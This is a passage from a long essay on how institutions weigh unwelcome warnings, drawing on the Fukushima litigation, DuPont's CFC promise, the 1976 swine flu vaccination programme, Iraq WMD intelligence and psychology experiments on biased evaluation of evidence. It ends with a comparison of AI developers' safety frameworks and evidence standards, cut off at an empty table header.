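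Asking for a study was sensible on these numbers. At 1 in 500 per year, the chance that the earthquake would strike during a three-year study was about 0.6%, and the result could have spared the company a very expensive breakwater. Doing nothing else for those three years is much harder to defend. Watertight doors and better-protected emergency power supplies would have cost far less than a breakwater, so much weaker evidence would have justified them. The Tokai plant, further down the coast, raised the wall around its cooling pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished in March 2011, but the wave stayed below the new wall and the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor.

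### The courts' answers

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the forecast was reliable enough to require action. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence resulting in death. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the forecast was too uncertain to require a shutdown. The Tokyo High Court agreed in 2023. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March 2025, after the third defendant, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

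A different bench of the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite view in July 2022, in a civil suit by TEPCO shareholders. It found the forecast scientifically credible enough that executives had to respond. The judges accepted that Muto could reasonably refer the forecast for study, but not that he could leave the plant unprotected during the study. They held that sealing the main buildings and equipment rooms against water could probably have prevented the disaster, and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025. It held that the forecast had not given the executives enough reason to foresee such a tsunami, so they had not breached their duty by failing to order protection.

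In June 2022, the Supreme Court avoided the question in a case that evacuees brought against the government. It ruled that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed for the calculated 15.7-metre tsunami. The court thought that this wall would not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was much larger and its waves came from a different direction. One of the four justices dissented.

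The two district court rulings differ partly because the judges considered different precautions. The criminal court considered shutting down a large power station on a disputed forecast, which would have been very costly, so it required strong evidence. The civil court considered watertight doors and accepted weaker evidence. The courts also decided different legal questions under different standards of proof. The acquittal means that the evidence was not strong enough to hold Muto criminally liable for failing to stop the reactors. It does not settle whether a prudent operator would have protected the emergency generators.

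## Ozone, swine flu and Iraqi weapons

Before Challenger, Davis-Besse and Fukushima, someone gave a warning and the people in charge largely carried on. It may be right that institutions should act on weaker evidence, but these cases can't establish it, because a list of disasters leaves out every warning that an institution was right to ignore.

Suppose 1,000 organisations receive equally strong warnings, 20 of the warnings are correct, and nobody acts on any of them. Historians will study the 20 disasters and find a neglected warning before each. Few will study the other 980 organisations, where nothing happened. If all 1,000 had changed their plans, 980 would have done so needlessly. Even if a change of plan always worked, acting on every warning would have been worthwhile only if a disaster did more than 50 times as much harm as a change of plan. Historians could not work out that figure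 from the 20 disasters alone, because it depends on the total number of warnings.

Drawing general conclusions from cases chosen for their outcome leads to *selection bias*, which also distorted the temperature comparison before the Challenger launch.

Cases in which an institution did act on a disputed claim are a partial corrective. They show the harm a false alarm can do, and how an institution behaves after it has said what evidence would change its mind. They can't supply the missing rate, because historians choose the memorable ones here too. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2020), for example, recalls the 1976 swine flu programme as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government.

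### DuPont's promise

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could thin the ozone layer. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they reach the ozone layer intact. There they break down and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The argument was theoretical, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

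DuPont made about half of the CFCs in the United States and a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it promised to stop if the danger proved real, but its representatives stated the condition differently on different occasions. In April a Dr Coffman told state legislators that the company would withdraw the products if studies showed that they harmed the ozone, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). In a *New York Times* advertisement that June, the company said it would need "reputable evidence" that CFCs created a health hazard by depleting the ozone layer. DuPont told Congress it would stop if credible data showed that people could not use a CFC "without a threat to health" (Smith 1998).

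Proving a threat to health takes more evidence than proving damage to ozone, because critics must also show how much extra ultraviolet light reaches the ground and how it affects people. None of the three statements specified how much ozone loss would count or who would judge the evidence. In practice, DuPont decided for itself whether the evidence was reputable.

For a decade DuPont had reasonable grounds for saying that nobody had met the condition. A 1981 industry assessment, made public by the United Nations Environment Programme, includes DuPont's estimate that ozone had increased by 1.0% during the 1970s, give or take 1.2 percentage points. This was good evidence that no large loss had happened yet, but weak evidence against the theory, which predicted that chlorine would build up for decades before the damage became serious. Forecasts of the eventual damage also fell. *There's Money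 in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted a loss of 16%, but a few years later it predicted only 2 to 4%.

Others had acted on the same theory much sooner. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other firms followed, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. A lower action threshold for aerosols explains much of the difference. Johnson Wax could switch propellants at little cost, whereas refrigerators would have needed a new chemical and often new machinery.

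DuPont had some influence over that cost. It had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, though estimates of its spending differ widely. Smith puts it at $3 million to $4 million a year, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a total of about $70 million for the second half of the decade. The company stopped in the early 1980s because the known substitutes were expensive or toxic and customers would not choose them while they could buy CFCs. Stopping made commercial sense, but it meant that a ban would remain costly and DuPont would still need strong evidence to justify one.

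### From a limit to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Researchers disagreed about the cause. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant depletion in almost every scenario they tried. That September DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions, though it still denied any immediate hazard and thought the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. In the 1970s the company had treated such uncertainty as a reason to wait. It now placed the burden of proof for this one measure on those who wanted growth, arguing that it would be "prudent" to limit emissions in the meantime because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

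In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Hoffman and Wells report in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that the negotiators did not take into account early findings suggesting that ozone had already thinned over much of the globe. Governments therefore accepted deep cuts before the strongest evidence was available.

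On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise in his reply of 4 March but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, includes a longer extract, in which he argued that no one could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. By then scientists flying through the Antarctic hole had found chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. Heckert was in effect asking for a measurement of CFCs' share of the damage, a requirement that none of the 1975 statements had mentioned.

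Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It set no date, though it hoped to have new refrigerants within five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company's own analysis projected that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if countries carried out the Montreal cuts early.

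Dwight Bedsole of DuPont later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont hardly needed to discuss it, because the company had turned towards substitutes in 1986. CFCs earned little, and the industry had too many factories. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them, but customers would not pay that much unless governments removed the cheaper CFCs from the market. An international treaty also appealed to DuPont because the American aerosol ban had cost US producers an estimated 20% of the world market while European companies went on selling.

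The evidence changed between 4 and 24 March, while the treaty stayed the same and the substitutes were no closer to being ready, so the panel's report probably explains when DuPont acted. Profits and regulation better explain why it could afford to. The report may have influenced DuPont partly through politics, since the company's managers knew that the findings would soon bring stricter rules. Nobody can tell from this one case what DuPont would have done if the evidence had been as strong but the substitutes had no prospect of working.

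In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas later set the end of the century as the company's target for stopping production. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, and said that the US government had asked it to. Smith regards this as breaking the promise. The company could reply that it had never promised to stop at once, because the 1975 statements had also left the timing open.

### Swine flu in 1976

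In January and February 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Government scientists found that he had caught a kind of swine flu virus that doctors had not seen in people since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009). Experts linked it to the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected a few hundred recruits.

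Manufacturers needed months to make a vaccine, so the government could not wait for a second outbreak before ordering one. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and Congress provided $135 million. After the programme ended, a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to study what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a proposal that might have prevented much of the trouble. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a pandemic was clearly under way. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million people, but he spoke so mildly that other members could barely remember his suggestion.

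His colleagues reasonably answered that influenza might cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Suppose a pandemic would kill 70,000 Americans, about as many as in 1957. Suppose also that vaccinating everyone in advance would prevent 35,000 of those deaths, that using a stockpile after the first outbreaks would prevent 20,000, and that a side effect of the vaccine would kill 100 people. Counting only deaths, vaccinating in advance is better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.3%, and better than stockpiling if it is above about 0.7%. These figures are illustrative, and counting money and public trust would raise both thresholds. Still, Ford's decision was not obviously foolish, even if a pandemic was unlikely.

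Once Ford had announced the programme, it was itself an institutional plan, and the evidence against it was that the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix in the spring or summer. Suppose an adviser had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and thought that a virus able to cause one would have had a 90% chance of spreading elsewhere by October. With no sign of spread, the probability falls to about 1.1%, which is still enough to justify vaccination on the figures above. If the chance of earlier spread was 95%, the probability falls to about 0.6%, and the stockpile is the better option. The decision to start injections therefore depended on how strongly the lack of spread counted against a pandemic, and officials needed to settle that before they committed to a starting date.

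Neustadt and Fineberg's central criticism of the swine flu programme is that no one fixed in advance what evidence would stop it. They also thought officials had decided too much too soon, because they could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it. The advice in *Reflections*, a chapter of their study, begins with GAO's main recommendation from 1977, that health officials who have to act on very limited data should set points at which they will formally reconsider. A review date helps little if the reviewers don't know what findings to look for. Neustadt later developed a general test, which he and the historian Ernest May named Alexander's question, of what new facts, known by what date, would make someone change a decision.

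Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. In late November doctors in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis or death. Similar reports followed from other states, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Its epidemiologists counted 532 cases among recently vaccinated people. Some would have fallen ill anyway, since the syndrome also occurs without vaccination. The epidemiologists estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case for every 100,000 adults vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

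A risk that small would have been acceptable in a pandemic. The programme stopped because a rare harm had appeared and the disease had not, although no one had said beforehand how rare a harm would have to be to be tolerable. The pandemic never came, and the public health authorities lost credibility, which could make people slower to believe their next warning. Any estimate of the harm done by a false alarm should include this effect.

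### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting between al-Qaeda's leaders and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Cheney added that this was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence", in a passage Suskind read on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. The exact words depend on Suskind's sources, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* criticised his book for having too many re-created conversations.

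A 1% chance of a nuclear attack easily justifies an investigation, and probably much more, but it doesn't justify treating the attack as certain. If an attack would cost $1 trillion and some measure would definitely prevent it, that measure is worth up to $1 trillion when the attack is certain, but only up to $10 billion when its probability is 1%. A government that followed the doctrine literally could therefore pay 100 times what the measure is worth, before counting any new dangers that its response created.

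No government could do this for every threat. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not. When North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States relied on diplomacy. That may have been sensible, because a war in Korea could have destroyed Seoul. But if officials weighed the consequences of war there, the doctrine alone does not explain why they chose war with Iraq.

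Officials did not present Iraq to the public as a 1% risk. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That October, American intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

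The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that most of the main judgements in the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had begun with a reasonable suspicion, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s. Over time, the commission found, they accepted almost any evidence that supported it and explained away the rest. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found in 2004 that the government's published case had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty they could not justify.

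### Whether the plan lowered the standard

The plan for war came early. President George W. Bush asked for updated war plans in the same month as Cheney's briefing. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, back from Washington, told a Downing Street meeting that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", according to the minutes.

That was one official's impression, and neither the Senate committee nor the Silberman–Robb commission found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Governments that opposed the war also suspected Iraq of hiding weapons. The analysts also had reason to worry about underestimating Iraq, because inspectors had found after the Gulf War of 1991 that its nuclear programme was much more advanced than the CIA had thought. That experience could have led the agency to lower its standard of proof even if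 it had no wish for an invasion.

The evidence of bias is stronger among policymakers. Officials relied on the agencies' view that Iraq had weapons. The agencies were much more doubtful that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, but officials suggested a partnership anyway, and the Senate committee found in 2008 that the intelligence had not substantiated it. A reviewer in Consortium News likewise argues that the one percent doctrine marginalised the CIA when its facts were inconvenient. If officials had simply deferred to the agencies, they would have dropped the claim about al-Qaeda, so they seem to have accepted expert opinion only when it supported the war.

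United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited several hundred sites over the next four months without finding stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The Council had placed the burden on Iraq to give a full account of its weapons. Iraq's record of deceit was a good reason for that, but a country that has secretly destroyed its weapons cannot easily prove that none are left. The inspections could supply some of the missing proof, so there was a good case for waiting unless the danger was immediate. Keeping an army in the desert for months would have been expensive, but much cheaper than the war. The United States and its allies nevertheless invaded 13 days after Blix spoke.

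### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Smith thinks DuPont should have published objective standards of proof and stopped production once the evidence met them. AI developers have since made similar commitments about their own models. A published standard is harder to reinterpret than the phrase "reputable evidence", but someone still has to decide whether the evidence meets it. In 1987 a NASA scientist reported that satellite readings showed a 4% loss of ozone over seven years. The reported loss might have met almost any standard, but satellite instruments can drift, and scientists set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out how reliable the readings were.

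DuPont found the panel's findings hard to reject. The panel was independent of the company, but McFarland had served on it as the only member from industry, so DuPont could hardly claim that the scientists had ignored its side. The swine flu programme had no equivalent panel, because the officials and advisers best placed to review the programme had recommended it. Iraq had independent inspectors, but the American government had not agreed that their findings could stop the war. Independent review has little effect unless the institution accepts beforehand that the reviewers may rule against its plan.

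DuPont and the Bush administration also erred in opposite directions. DuPont asked for more evidence that its product was dangerous than its promise had required, while the administration accepted too little evidence that Iraq was dangerous. Advice to take warnings more seriously would have helped DuPont but made the administration's error worse. A better test is whether an institution would accept evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion. It is hard to imagine anyone in Washington questioning the inspectors' reliability if one of those several hundred inspections had found a store of nerve gas.

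## Experiments on how people judge unwelcome evidence

In an experiment, a researcher can give two groups the same evidence and change only which conclusion it supports or how welcome that conclusion is. This comparison isn't possible for the Iraq inspections, which nobody can rerun to see how Washington would have treated a discovery of nerve gas. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students, and some of their best-known results have held up better than others.

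### The strip that never turned green

*Motivated scepticism* is the tendency to examine evidence more critically when it points to an unwelcome conclusion. Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on it in 1992. In one of them, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and told others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the result was bad news only for the second group.

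People who received the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. In this experiment and a similar one, they also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result. In the remaining experiment, participants turned over cards to learn how intelligent a student was. Decision Science News reports that when they disliked the student, they turned over only a few cards before reaching an unfavourable conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996) similarly found that people scrutinised written arguments for longer and judged them weaker when the arguments contradicted their beliefs.

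Extra checking of unwelcome results can do harm even if every check is fair. Suppose a company accepts a safety test if the product passes, but repeats the test up to twice if it fails, stopping at the first pass. If a dangerous product has a 10% chance of passing each independent test, the repeats raise its overall chance of passing from 10% to about 27%.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each read two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the quality of the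 methods could not explain why the two sides rated the studies differently. Both sides rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing. Participants also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views, an effect known as attitude polarisation.

Later work supports the first finding better than the second. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, people read a newspaper article about a brain study of whether the death penalty deters crime, and their ratings of the neuroscience depended on whether the result suited their view. The effect was moderate (partial eta squared of 0.062). It accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

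The evidence of polarisation came from asking people how much their attitudes had changed. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, an article about violent video games, notes that later studies reproduced this reported change but did not find it when they measured attitudes before and after. If anything, attitudes had moved slightly towards the middle. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation happens, but infrequently. Guess and Coppock (2020), who also repeated the 1979 experiment, found no sign in three large survey experiments that unwelcome information pushes people further the other way. Managers who dislike a warning are therefore more likely to change their views too little than to become more committed to their plan.

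### What a strong prior justifies

Uneven scrutiny can be defended as rational. A person who already has good evidence that a plan is safe should suspect an error when a single study finds it dangerous, much as a physicist suspects the equipment when a particle seems to travel faster than light. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarisation is consistent with evaluating evidence without bias.

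Suppose that 80% of a laboratory's studies are sound and give the right answer, while the other 20% are flawed and give either answer at random. The laboratory reports that a plan is dangerous. The table shows what two readers should conclude if they agree about the laboratory's reliability but start with different beliefs about whether the plan is dangerous.

| | Reader who thought the plan safe | Reader who thought it dangerous |
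|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger before the report | 5% | 95% |
| Probability that the study is flawed, given its result | 71% | 12% |
| Probability of danger after the report | 32% | 99% |

The readers disagree sharply about the quality of the study, as the students did about the death penalty studies, and neither has made a mistake. The first reader should still raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 32%, even though they think the study is probably flawed, because a report of danger is nine times as likely if the danger is real (90%) as if it isn't (10%). That ratio is the same whatever the reader believed beforehand.

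A sceptical reader can easily use the prior twice by mistake. Having concluded that the study has a 71% chance of being flawed, the reader might then treat it as the work of a laboratory that is wrong 71% of the time. This lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 1.8, so the probability of danger rises only to about 9%. If the threshold for action is 20%, counting the prior twice reverses the decision.

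To separate the effect of a strong prior from that of bias, a researcher has to vary how welcome a result is while keeping its probability the same. The saliva test comes close, because participants knew nothing about the enzyme. But most of them probably expected to be healthy, so the bad result may have been surprising as well as unwelcome. They also had a practical reason to repeat the test, since acting on a false diagnosis could be harmful.

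That practical reason often supports the opposite conclusion when a plan could cause a catastrophe. If missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, a reassuring result may deserve harder checking than an alarming one. An organisation that checks only the alarming results needs to explain why, and having already been fairly sure the plan was safe may not be a good enough reason.

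Researchers can also ask people to judge a study's method before they see its result. Someone with a strong prior against the result can approve the method and still say afterwards that the study probably went wrong. But if they object to features of the method they had accepted, a strong prior doesn't explain the change.

### When luck looks like safety

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

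In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, according to the materials Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Some increase in confidence after a lucky escape is reasonable. If an engineer gives equal weight to failure rates of 5% and 20%, the average is 12.5%. After three uneventful attempts, the 5% rate looks more likely and the average falls to about 10.6%. This small drop wouldn't justify much more risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants had learned in this way, and concluded that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A rational response to evidence would not produce that pattern. Engineers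 and managers may have reacted similarly as shuttles with damaged seals kept returning safely.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, includes the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. In that paper, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect and encouraged precautions.

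False alarms don't always make people complacent. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead. According to Dillon's *Close encounters*, researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect on evacuation when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, and did not find one. The loss of public trust after the swine flu programme, which also harmed people, may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of other false alarms.

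### More money for a failing plan

*Escalation of commitment* means continuing to invest in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, whereas the other groups gave the previously chosen division about $8 million to $9 million. Staw attributed this to self-justification, with people investing more to avoid admitting that they had chosen badly.

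Two teams have since repeated the experiment closely. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), tested 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to a division that had done well, and who had chosen the division made no measurable difference. The team had dropped a step in which students justified their first choice in writing. That omission might matter if people escalate to defend a position they have stated.

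*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) used Staw's materials with 400 online participants and reported partial support. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
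| Someone else | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

Participants gave a division more money if they had chosen it themselves. The difference was $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones, whereas in Staw's data it was much larger after bad results than after good ones. Self-justification doesn't easily explain a larger difference after good results, because people whose choice has succeeded have nothing to justify. A simpler explanation is that people who pick a division usually think it is the better one, while those who inherit a choice might have preferred the other. Even participants whose own choice had failed put more than half of the new money into the other division.

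Other experiments suggest that the problem is how people interpret new information. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for a failing investment evaluated the information they had in a way that favoured reinvestment, which partly explained why they put in more money. They did not search selectively for good news. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, studied decisions about new products and found that people could escalate their commitment to a product without having made the original decision. Favourable beliefs about the product persisted and distorted how people interpreted later results. If so, a new manager who inherits the previous one's beliefs may repeat the error.

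An organisation may also reward persistence. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people placed more trust in decision-makers who escalated their commitment. A leader who abandons a plan because of a warning may lose trust even if the decision was right.

Groups can also carry on after they understand the danger. In Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, participants played the board of a drug company selling a dangerous product. None of the 57 groups in the control condition agreed to withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to keep it on the market. When Armstrong described the decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. The role seems to have changed what participants were willing to do about the evidence, since they probably understood it and didn't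 have unusual morals.

Real boards and regulators have lawyers and outside reviewers, and their members have careers at stake, which could reduce these tendencies or make them worse. Some researchers have studied participants who more closely resemble these decision-makers. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having once persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having once dropped a promising one. But applying any of these findings to a nuclear regulator or an AI company still requires inference. A more direct test would give an AI developer's staff the same safety evaluation, with the result reversed for half of them, and compare how the two groups rated its method.

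### Judging decisions by how they turned out

The same problem affects anyone who reads a case history. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what one knows about the choice. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five studies with undergraduates, published in 1988. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with heart trouble although 8% of patients died from the operation. Participants judged the decision more favourably if they learned that the man had survived than if he had died, though they understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. Some participants were asked whether outcomes should count in such judgements. They said no, but outcomes had influenced their ratings anyway. A preregistered online replication published in 2023 found the effect again.

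In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a related effect, *hindsight bias*, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told a second group that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group thought the evidence justified the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it.

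Readers of the Challenger and Fukushima cases are in the position of the second group. But an outcome can still be evidence about how large the risk was. If someone thought before the launch that a 1% and a 13% chance of losing Challenger were equally plausible, the loss should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 93%. To call the decision unreasonable, they also have to show that the managers could have recognized the higher risk from the evidence available before the launch, as the statisticians tried to do with the records of earlier flights.

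### Which remedies work

Telling people to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment in 1984 with two different instructions. The bias remained when they asked students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but it disappeared when they asked students whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

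Planning when to reconsider a decision may also help. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had participants form an if-then plan to deliberate at a critical point. In three experiments, one with a standard investment task and two based on poker, this reduced the tendency to stick with a failing course of action. The plan set only when participants would consider the new information and left their conclusion open.

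Organisations can also have someone other than the original decision-maker make later decisions. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. The idea fits Staw's explanation better than it fits the evidence that beliefs can persist without personal responsibility. A reviewer from outside the project, who has not absorbed its assumptions, might therefore do better than a new manager from inside it.

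Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared techniques for reducing people's commitment to a failing course of action and found three most effective. The first made bad outcomes less threatening to the decision-maker. The second set a minimum target in advance and committed people to changing course if they missed it. The third judged people on how they had made the decision rather than on its result, which would also guard against outcome bias. The effectiveness of this third technique is now in doubt, because FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt that failed to reproduce the effects of accountability even with materials close to the originals.

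A hiring experiment also supports fixing criteria in advance. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate candidates for police chief, some with more street experience and others with more education. Participants gave more weight to whichever strength the male candidate had. When they had to commit to criteria before learning the candidates' sex, this discrimination disappeared. An organisation that sets its standard of proof after receiving a warning can likewise choose one that favours the answer it wants.

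In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US heart institute, whose researchers had begun to register their main outcome publicly before they had results. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. This was a historical comparison, not an experiment, so better standard treatment could explain some of the fall. But so large a drop is hard to explain unless some earlier researchers had chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing their data.

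## What evidence AI developers say would change their plans

AI developers have tried to bind themselves in advance, much as researchers do when they register a trial's main outcome. Since 2023, many have published safety frameworks that state what findings about their own models would make them add safeguards, delay a release or stop development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists eight companies whose frameworks include conditions for halting development, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Meta. However, each company can revise its framework and largely decides for itself whether the evidence meets its conditions.

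Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says stronger safeguards apply. One example is the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon.

### Three standards of evidence

A company can wait to apply stronger safeguards until testing shows that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can apply them unless testing rules out a crossing (the *rule-out standard*). It can also refuse to go ahead without a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them too.

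Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. A company that waits for proof releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. A company using the rule-out standard adds stronger safeguards before releasing it. A company that requires a safety case releases the model only if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The rule-out standard and the safety case both put the burden of proof on the developer, but failing to meet it costs much more when the default is to stop than when it is to add safeguards. This difference affects how much doubt should be enough to trigger the default. In a hypothetical example, a disaster from misuse would cost $100 billion, and a model with the dangerous ability would have a 1% chance of causing one. Safeguards that cost $20 million and halve this risk are worthwhile if the chance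 that the model has the ability is above 4%, so an evaluator who is 95% sure that it lacks the ability should still support them. Cancelling the model would remove the whole risk, but if that cost $600 million, it would be worthwhile only if the chance that the model has the ability were above 60%. A company can therefore consistently accept the rule-out standard for safeguards and ask for much stronger evidence before it abandons a model.

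### What the four frameworks require

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July, and Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but the company said in a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI (2026)). Meta tested its Muse Spark model under an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta says defines threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds. The table gives the terms of Meta's earlier framework, published in February 2025.

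| Developer | Trigger | Evidence required | Who judges | What follows | Can rivals' conduct relax the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
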